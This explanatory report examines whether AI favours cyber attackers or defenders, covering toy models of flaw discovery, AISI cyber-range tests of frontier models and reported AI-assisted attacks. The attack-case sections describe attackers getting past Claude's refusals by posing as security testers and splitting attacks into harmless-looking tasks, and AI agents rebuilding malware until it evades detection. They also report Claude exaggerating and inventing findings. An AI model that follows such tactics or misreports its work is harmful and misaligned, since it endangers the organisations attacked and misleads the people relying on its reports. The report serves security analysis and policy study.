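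The number of open flaws is also a poor guide to what an attack costs. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each flaw costs $10,000 to find, and the attacker and defender each find 10. If the defender has fixed one of the attacker's 10, nine are still open, and each has cost the attacker about $11,000. If AI then cuts the cost of finding a flaw to $100 and each side finds 90, nine of the attacker's flaws are again open, but each has cost only $1,000. To raise that cost back to $11,000, the defender would have to find more than 99% of the flaws and get every user to install the fixes. Defenders can therefore bring the number of open flaws back to its old level while attacks remain much cheaper than before.

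### New code, shared discoveries and people

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear while attackers and defenders are searching. But developers keep adding code, and AI helps them write it faster. Defenders can cover nearly everything only if they find flaws faster than developers introduce them. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats flaws as a queue in which new ones keep arriving and each stays until a defender deals with it or an attacker exploits it. In one example, AI quadruples both the arrival of flaws and the rate of attack while the defence's capacity stays fixed. The backlog and the rate of exploitation both grow significantly.

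*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds the possibility that attackers attract other attackers, in which case the expected number of exploits can grow without limit. Defenders in this model find flaws and patch them, and if they balance their resources well between the two, they can withstand a stronger attraction among attackers before losing control. Putting all resources into finding flaws would therefore be a mistake if nobody has time to patch them.

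The toy model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If each side finds 50 flaws and the defender has found half of the attacker's 50, 25 stay open. If the defender has found 80% of them, only 10 do. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may find more of the same flaws as each other than human researchers do, which would favour the defender. That is a reasonable hope if both sides use similar AI models, but an attacker who knows which tools defenders use has a strong incentive to look for flaws those tools tend to miss.

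Many attacks do not need a software flaw. An opinion article in Washington Technology (2026) argues that most organisations suffer from stolen credentials and targeted phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into handing over access. It cites a breach of axios, a widely used software package, which happened after attackers spent a week deceiving people. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing to future work. It is not obvious that their result would apply to it, because each new employee can fall for an old trick, while programmers can fix a software flaw once for everyone.

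Finally, in the model, both sides invest equally. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that the scaling result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. A company that spends nothing gets no benefit from the downward half of the curve, no matter how good the available tools are.

### What else AI changes

Lohn collects nine arguments that cyberspace favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers, then asks how AI would affect each. He calls his individual assessments preliminary and draws no overall conclusion from them, but they help show where the advantage might come from.

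Expert-level AI could favour defenders if it became widely available. Large companies employ security experts round the clock, but most organisations, including much critical infrastructure, cannot. With such AI, a small organisation could protect itself about as well as a large company does today, and might even be harder to attack because it has fewer systems to defend. Defenders can also run large models on their own computers and easily scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, while an intruder inside their network would risk detection by scanning it there or sending it elsewhere. Defenders lose this advantage when attackers can study the software on their own computers, as with open-source code.

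Speeding up some stages of an attack or a defence does little if another stage stays slow. Lohn thinks defenders may gain more than attackers from speed in one important area, installing fixes, because attackers already move fast. But defenders have to keep their systems running. They cannot restart a hospital's computers every hour, and they need to know that a fix will not crash them. Many also need approval before they disconnect a machine or buy a new tool. An AI system that only writes fixes faster may not shorten these delays, and attackers usually face fewer of them.

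Widespread use of AI also changes what there is to attack. A coding model that tends to repeat a mistake could put it into thousands of products. Lohn adds that people may forget how to operate equipment by hand, or manufacturers may remove the manual controls, as in a car without a steering wheel. Either would weaken one of the main reasons cyberattacks have not yet caused a catastrophe, which is that people can still operate equipment by hand.

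Corsi and colleagues look instead at the AI systems themselves and list six factors: what a system can do, who has access to it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the society into which developers release it. They think harmful uses are often easier to develop, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. But the same system may favour offence in one field and defence in another. They do not weight the factors, so their list cannot show which side has the advantage overall.

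### Does an attacker need to succeed only once?

According to a well-known maxim in computer security, a defender must stop every attack while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Lohn includes this among the arguments for offence, but among the arguments for defence he includes the opposite, that one mistake at any stage can end an attack. An intruder may have to get past a firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and move data out without triggering an alarm.

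Both arguments are correct, because one is about a series of attacks and the other is about the steps within each attack. Suppose an intrusion has eight steps and the attacker has a 70% chance of completing each one undetected. A single intrusion then succeeds about 6% of the time. An attacker who can make 50 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, but one who can make only five before the defenders trace and block the operation has a 26% chance. The maxim therefore holds best when attackers can easily try again after a failure and defenders learn nothing from it. AI could make repeated attempts much easier. It could also help defenders learn from each failure and share warnings, which would make later attempts less likely to work.

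AI may also change the attacker's chance of success at each step. If that chance rises from 70% to 85%, the chance of completing all eight steps rises from 6% to 27%. If better monitoring lowers the chance per step to 50%, an attacker who tries 50 times has only an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. But some attacks take very few steps. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read other users' private information directly from exposed servers.

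Lohn also imagines a strong defending system that blocks a million methods of attack and a weaker attacking system that finds only a thousand. The attacker needs just one method that the defender has not blocked. If the defender has covered 99.9% of all methods and the attacker's thousand are a random sample, there is a 63% chance that at least one will work. If the stronger system finds every method that the weaker one can find, the chance is zero. How far the maxim applies to AI thus depends partly on how much the two sides' discoveries overlap.

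*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites an earlier study of 23 contests between AI agents, in which defenders patched 54.3% of flaws and attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. Once defenders also had to keep their services available and prevent every intrusion, their advantage was no longer statistically significant. These added requirements are a real burden on defenders, but 23 contests are too few to show that the two sides were equal.

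The balance also depends on how many times an attacker must succeed to reach their goal. One success is enough to steal a secret or to release a pathogen that spreads by itself. An attacker who wants to stay inside a network may have to break in again each time they are discovered. Halving world output would take thousands of attacks on the scale of NotPetya.

### The transition and the long run

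Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that automated flaw-finding will favour attackers at first and defenders later, although they consider the short-run effect ambiguous because the two sides may start finding the same flaws. Fixing flaws takes time, so attackers have an opening even if everyone gets a new tool on the same day. Suppose both sides in the toy model suddenly find 90 of the 100 flaws. All 90 are open to the attacker until users start installing fixes. The average number of open flaws per user falls to about 50 when half the users have installed the fixes, to 25 when 80% have, and to 9 when everyone has. If defenders had the tool early enough to protect 80% of users before attackers got it, attackers would start with an average of 25 open flaws per user instead of 90. A head start of a few months could therefore help defenders a lot, provided the capability did not spread in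 the meantime.

Even if AI favours defence in the long run, a black ball remains possible because civilisation must first survive the transition. In Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan discuss Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws without expert guidance. They expect defence to gain "eventually, probably", especially in phones, web browsers and major internet services, whose makers can check and distribute fixes quickly. But they warn that a few years of constant hacks may come first. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on whether AI can reliably write and test fixes as well as find flaws. If it cannot, attackers will still have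 time to exploit flaws before fixes arrive.

Old machinery may never get the fix. A controller in a factory or power station may have no way to receive updates, its maker may have gone out of business, and stopping the equipment to work on it may be expensive or unsafe. Attackers can also share hardware flaws more freely than software flaws, because it matters less if defenders learn of a flaw they cannot repair. Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting such equipment behind a tightly restricted firewall that defenders can update. The flaw remains, but it is harder for attackers to reach.

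Human bodies are harder still to protect. Once someone has written and tested a software fix, copying it costs almost nothing, and a billion devices can download it within days. A vaccine has to go through trials, a factory has to make every dose, and someone has to give it to each person. No one can recall it from people's bodies if it turns out to be harmful. AI might greatly shorten vaccine design without doing much to speed up trials, manufacturing or delivery.

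Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition that the defender can cover every point looks very hard to meet in biology, though they did not model pathogens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. If so, better AI on both sides could bring the early gains for attackers without the later gains for defenders. Defences that work against many pathogens at once, such as cleaning indoor air, would help defenders, but people would still have to install the equipment one building at a time.

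## How far has AI cut the cost of breaking into computer systems?

To take over a company's network, an attacker has to study the target, find a way in, gain an administrator's powers on the first machine, move from there to other machines, and steal, lock or destroy what they came for, all while avoiding detection. A full operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to *Introducing SOLVE+*, a post by Irregular, which tests the offensive skills of AI models. Much of the cost of a serious intrusion is therefore skilled people's time, which AI could reduce.

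In controlled tests, AI models now do nearly all of these jobs without human help. The exceptions are the first break-in, because testers usually give the model some initial access, and avoiding detection, because most tests have had nobody trying to detect the model.

### Twenty hours of expert work

Many of the public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Its simplest tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

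Each exercise tests one skill, whereas a real attack combines dozens of steps. AISI therefore built a cyber range, which is a simulated network for practising attacks, and called it "The Last Ones". It represents a corporate network of about 20 machines, and an attack on it takes 32 steps, from the first survey to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and developers usually charge by the token.)

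Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview, and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Complete takeovers | Average steps, where reported |
|---|---|---|
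| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |

Ten attempts are too few to give precise rates, but a small improvement at each step could produce the jump from 3 completed attempts to 6. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of completing each step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real steps vary in difficulty and models tend to get stuck at particular ones.

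A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test showed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Both networks were easy targets, with no defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Their designers had also planted weaknesses, so there was always a way through, whereas a real attacker may spend days on a network that has no weakness they can use. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

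### The price of an attempt

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A human expert's 20 hours would cost $2,000 at an illustrative rate of $100 an hour. This comparison overstates the AI's cost advantage because Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of the takeover that the expert would finish.

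Dividing the cost of a run by the share of runs that succeed gives a fairer measure, because it includes the cost of failures. If an $85 run succeeds 30% of the time, each takeover costs about $280. At 60% it costs about $140. A stronger model may charge more per token, but even at five times the price, each takeover would cost about $1,400 at the lower success rate and $700 at the higher one. The saving on this task therefore ranges from fairly modest, with an expensive and unreliable model, to very large, with a cheap one that usually succeeds.

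Attackers may gain as much from not having to recruit experts. A company can hire a security expert for 20 hours, but a criminal has to find one who is willing to break the law and can be trusted. Anyone with a suitable model can run many copies of it at once.

AISI also tested two Chinese open-weight models. Using the developers' advertised prices, it estimated that a run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier, for a little over half the price. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model already behind the frontier. A thousand attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $1,190, but they would not help an attacker complete the task if all of them stalled at the same step.

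The low price matters more on shorter tasks, because once several models can do a job reliably, an attacker can choose the cheapest. On tasks where Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both succeeded every time, Opus cost an average of $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek's $0.28.

These prices cover only the computing, not the attacker's preparation, the accounts or servers they need, or anything they do with the stolen data. AISI's runs also started inside the network, so the figures do not include the cost of getting in.

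### Why the trend line broke

AISI measures progress by how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that models can complete. It estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 it calculated that this task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Over a year, task length would grow nearly threefold at the earlier rate and nearly sixfold at the later one.

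Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI does not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tests had too few hard tasks to find out. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The tests therefore cannot show whether the models could manage tasks of 15 hours or 150.

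That limit is low, so the estimates understate what an attacker with a bigger budget could achieve. They could also be off in either direction, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks, relied on experts' guesses for the rest, and had few timings for the six longest tasks. But the trend before Mythos Preview doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

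Other groups have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested ten professional security experts for comparison and estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024 alone. AISI derives a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general from the work of METR, a research non-profit.

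AI's hacking skills may have improved so quickly partly because hacking resembles ordinary programming. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that attack skills increasingly come as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working independently. A developer that wants to sell a better programming assistant may therefore also make the model better at breaking into systems, even without training it to attack anything.

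### From a flaw to a working attack

An attacker who finds a software flaw still has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software's makers never intended. This can be much harder than finding the flaw, so exploits can be expensive. Exploits for zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) in web browsers can cost from a few hundred thousand to several million dollars, according to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. According to the same commentary, Mythos Preview reportedly helped identify 271 flaws in the Firefox browser.

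Multiplying the two figures would be wrong, because a market price includes the value of secrecy and the seller's profit as well as the labour. Nobody disclosed how severe the 271 flaws were, and many flaws are useless to an attacker, or useful only in combination with others. An earlier Claude Opus model found 22 Firefox flaws, 14 of which were of high severity. The price of exploits does show how much an attacker could save if a model could produce the finished attack.

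Any claim about the cost of finding a flaw needs the same care. If each search costs $50 and one in a hundred succeeds, finding a flaw costs $5,000 on average, because nobody knows beforehand which search will succeed. Checking that the flaw is real adds to the cost.

OpenAI has tested the later stage, turning known flaws into working attacks. Its *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of this skill. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra took control far more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During the test it also found two zero-days and used them in an attack, and OpenAI began reporting them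 to the software's maintainers.

If a specialist needs several weeks to write an exploit, most users have time to install the fix first. A model that writes one in hours removes most of that time, even if it never finds a new flaw.

### Why OpenAI called Astra “Critical”

Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules on dangerous capabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. In September it decided that Astra had. Its reason, given in OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, was that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

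This is a claim about what the model can do, not a forecast of catastrophe. It is also based on exploit tests that OpenAI ran on a special-access version of Astra, which has fewer restrictions than the version most customers get.

Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In one set of 226 challenges built on real systems, Astra solved 86 (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). But Irregular found no improvement in evading detection, and Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. Both findings fit OpenAI's description only if "well-protected" means less than the best protection available.

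Developers who grade their own models have mixed incentives. A frightening result is good publicity, but it also obliges the company to restrict a product it wants to sell. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating when it launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software against models like Mythos Preview. Some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of security tests. That is a good reason not to treat Mythos Preview as unique, but a poor reason to dismiss the danger, because it means that two companies had built such a model within weeks of each other.

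### A harder network

AISI published a more demanding test of Astra on 1 December 2026. The new range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate zones, a special workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated security software on its machines. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Most importantly, nobody planted an attack route through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the range took five months to build and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

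GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, with one other run cut short by an unrelated fault, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) confirms that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in twelve runs are too many to put down to luck, but they do not prove that a model always succeeds, since a true success rate of 80% would produce that result about 7% of the time.

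GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No completed run failed, so there is no cost of failed runs to add. At the illustrative wage of $100 an hour, $168 would pay for less than two hours of a human expert's time.

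The test's biggest flaw was its starting point. AISI meant the models to start outside the network and break in, but a set-up error let them reach internal systems from the beginning, although they had no login details. The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do after getting a foothold, and much weaker evidence of how they would get one.

Zero Energy's network was also simpler than those of many real companies. It was small, no staff used it, and it had none of the old, forgotten equipment that accumulates in most organisations. Most organisations use cloud services to manage logins, but Zero Energy did not. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked fixes released from September 2026 onwards. Some of these differences made the attack easier, but others may have made it harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security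 Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' technical skill, which might improve with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human adviser. But a real attacker might do worse, because they would have to deal with defenders.

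### When somebody is watching

Zero Energy had automated security software but no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alarm and shut the intruder out. Haigh warned against reading the result as evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

Earlier models were clumsy at avoiding detection. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of cyber ranges published in June, includes tests of attacking AIs against defences. The models missed less obvious ways in, gave different results from one run to the next and often failed in the later stages of an attack. They also left warning signs and set off honeypots, decoy systems meant to expose intruders. The researchers concluded that AI systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. Astra came later and is far more capable, but Irregular's finding on evasion suggests that this weakness remained in September.

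If a security team stops nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise succeed, the AI cost of each success rises from $168 to $1,680, which many criminals could still afford. Making the attacker pay for extra runs is therefore not enough. Defenders also need to close the way in after the first alarm, or get the attacker's access to the model cut off.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, warn in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that attackers could exploit partly repaired systems faster and more cheaply than the usual tests suggest. They saw one AI model save time and money by building on the progress a different model had already made against the same target.

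AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards disabled, so the tests also leave out the effort an ordinary customer would need to get past refusals and monitoring. Attackers could avoid these safeguards by using open-weight models, which Haigh expects to match Astra's abilities during 2027.

Help Net Security also notes that AISI did not measure how much the models would improve a human attacker's speed, scale or chance of success compared with the other tools available. Security researchers call this improvement "uplift". A test in which the model works alone cannot show whether Astra would only make experts faster or would also let novices do an expert's work.

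### Cheaper, more frequent, more destructive

The tests are good evidence that AI has made some parts of an intrusion much cheaper. Attacks should increase if a shortage of skilled labour was holding attackers back, but cheaper intrusions may make less difference if the obstacle was collecting a ransom without getting caught.

The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The increase is worrying, but it doesn't measure the number of extra attacks, because some attackers who would have struck anyway have probably switched to AI, and victims may have become better at recognising its use.

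More attacks need not mean worse ones either. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. If AI doubled the number of minor attacks but the number of nationally significant ones stayed at 80, many people would suffer, but the country would be no closer to a catastrophe. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will probably let hostile actors work faster, more efficiently and at a larger scale without fundamentally changing their goals.

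To make attacks more destructive, AI would have to help attackers reach more victims at once or do damage that takes longer to repair. Cooling Tower is the AISI test closest to the second kind of harm, because it involves physical equipment. Mythos Preview completed it three times, which is a reason to take the possibility of longer-lasting damage seriously, though the test network was small and undefended.

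The price of AI would deter almost no one who could do damage on the scale of NotPetya. At the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, the 6,000 such attacks a year needed to halve world output would cost about $1 million. But each of AISI's runs took over one small simulated network, not the computers of companies around the world.

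## What have attackers done with AI so far?

Attackers have used AI to spy on governments, steal huge collections of personal data and extort money from companies. None of the main public cases has come near the damage NotPetya caused in 2017, even though the newest models can take over a test network for a few hundred dollars. Most of the details come from AI developers and security companies. They are often the only ones able to see the attacks, but they also have products to sell.

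### A spying campaign run mostly by Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers were a well-resourced Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. They tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

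People chose the targets and tricked Claude into helping by posing as employees of a security firm that was testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy agency. A person had to approve the move from searching to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In one example, one to four hours of Claude's work needed two to ten minutes of a person's time.

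Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. If the tactical work left to people were the only limit on the group, it could run five to ten times as many operations as it could by hand. But the estimate doesn't account for how important each task was or for the time spent building the system. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

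Experts were divided over Anthropic's claim of a world first, according to reporting cited in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, an article on a later breach. There is good reason for doubt, because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that other security companies could have used to check its account. The main evidence is Claude's usage records, which Anthropic holds. Anthropic volunteered the faults that made Claude a worse hacker, which makes its account more believable. Even if every detail is right, the case shows AI saving professionals labour, and it provides little evidence about whether AI can make up for a lack of skill.

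### Six hundred firewalls

A campaign that Amazon uncovered in early 2026 is a better test of that. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that apparently wanted money. Between 11 January and 18 February, they got into more than 600 FortiGate devices, or about 15 a day, in more than 55 countries. These devices are firewalls that guard the edge of an organisation's network.

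The attackers looked for firewalls with control pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second login check. They didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls. They used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and suggest what to try next inside a victim's network, and they ran well-known hacking programs themselves. In several organisations they copied the whole database of login credentials. They also went after backup servers, as criminals often do before they lock a victim's files and demand a ransom. Amazon does not report that they locked any files or made any money.

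The attackers mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. If a target had installed its updates or closed the relevant connections, they couldn't adapt the AI's plan and moved on to an easier target. Their notes describe one victim's key systems as "well-protected". Amazon could read those notes because the attackers had left them, along with their plans and victims' data, on a server anyone could open.

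AI therefore let a weak attacker target far more victims without much improving the chance of success against a well-run network. Amazon concludes that basic security measures still work. It has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells security tools, but the attackers' records of their failures support the conclusion.

### The Mexican records

The Israeli start-up Gambit Security says that attackers used AI to steal data from Mexican government agencies, starting in December 2025. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports Gambit's first account, which described an unknown hacker who was active for about a month. By April, according to Live Science, Gambit described a small group that had breached nine agencies over two and a half months. Gambit does not think a foreign government was behind the attacks.

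Gambit says Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity. The attackers wrote more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands. They used an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, to analyse data from 305 servers and gave the resulting reports to Claude. Claude refused some requests and questioned others throughout the campaign. At one point it objected that a legitimate tester would not need to hide their actions. But the attackers got past its safeguards in about 40 minutes.

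The stolen data reportedly included 195 million taxpayer records and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the taxpayer records cannot all be for different living residents. They may include companies, duplicates or people who have died.

Several of the alleged victims dispute the story. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that attackers had got into its systems. SC Media reports that the federal tax authority also dismissed the claim. But Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and confirmed that the hacker had eventually got round Claude's safeguards. That makes it hard to doubt that somebody ran such a campaign, but it doesn't confirm how much they took. OpenAI says its tools refused the hacker's forbidden requests, whereas Gambit says ChatGPT gave advice on moving through the networks. Gambit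 had a strong reason to want attention, since it published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

Nobody has established what the attackers did with the data, if anything. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, says they had enough access to delete everything and make the systems unrecoverable. If he is right, Mexico escaped much worse damage only because the attackers had other aims.

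### A zero-day that may never have worked

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Several established criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once. It let them skip the second login check in a popular tool for managing computers, but they still needed each victim's username and password.

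Google has "high confidence" that AI helped find the flaw as well as exploit it, though it doesn't think the criminals used its own model, Gemini. It points to the script's textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and invented severity score, which are good evidence that AI wrote the script but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw. Google adds that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a kind that language models are good at spotting and older scanning tools tend to miss.

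Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and the maker released a fix. No damage is known. Google says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with its use.

### From spies to students

By the summer of 2026, much less elite groups were working the way GTG-1002 had. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, which the company chose because they were notable, not because they were typical.

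One was another state operation, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Anthropic counts more than 20 target organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine or military drones. The attackers' AI agents checked whether security products detected their malware, and rebuilt it until it went undetected. People mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. The attackers stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government body.

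Others were criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another breach, the attackers started with a single stolen login token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. Anthropic also found a group in China, including two undergraduates, whose AI system produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A lone French-speaking activist stole about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform.

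In November, Google reported at least one case in which no person intervened between the release of a software fix and a working attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). People had built the system and started it, but AI agents found the flaw by comparing the code before and after the fix, then built an exploit for it. RMF24's *Google alarmuje* identifies the targets as French media, entertainment and education websites. Realitatea's *Google* (2026) adds that Google found stolen data on the attackers' server, and that their Russian-language notes do not show that the Russian state was involved.

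The same month, the FBI warned that criminals had been using ARTEX, a free AI tool for testing security, since at least August. The bureau says the tool lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. Google's analysts found that such tools are faster but less stealthy, and that attackers still rely on stolen passwords and systems without the latest updates.

Governments and large companies reported more cases before the end of the year:

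- Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). This does not mean that 80% of such attacks succeed, because victims are less likely to notice the failures.
- India's cyber agency warned of AI-assisted attacks that trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, as The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports.
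- The security company TrendAI found a system of 44 AI agents that had checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses in October, at least 16 of them in Japan. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* gives its name as CyberStrikeAI.
- Microsoft linked CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider. The attackers reached subscriber records and planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

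Nicholas Butts, who directs Microsoft's policy on AI and cybersecurity, told NDTV that state hackers experimenting with AI are "still far away from the best humans". These cases mostly fit that view, since the attackers gained more in speed and scale than in ingenuity. The Chinese group's zero-days may be an exception.

### What the totals show

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or probably did. There were 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. The AI carried out part of the attack itself, rather than only assisting a person, in none of the 2024 cases, 13 from 2025 and 79 from 2026.

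The database counts published reports, so part of the rise may come from greater interest in the subject. The evidence is graded "confirmed" in 146 cases, but only 57 had reports from at least two independent publishers. The growth in AI's role within the attacks is probably better supported than the growth in their number, though dramatic cases of automation are also more likely to be reported.

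Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This gives some indication of demand, but it is a count of accounts rather than attacks. One person can open several accounts, and much of the malware may never have reached a victim.

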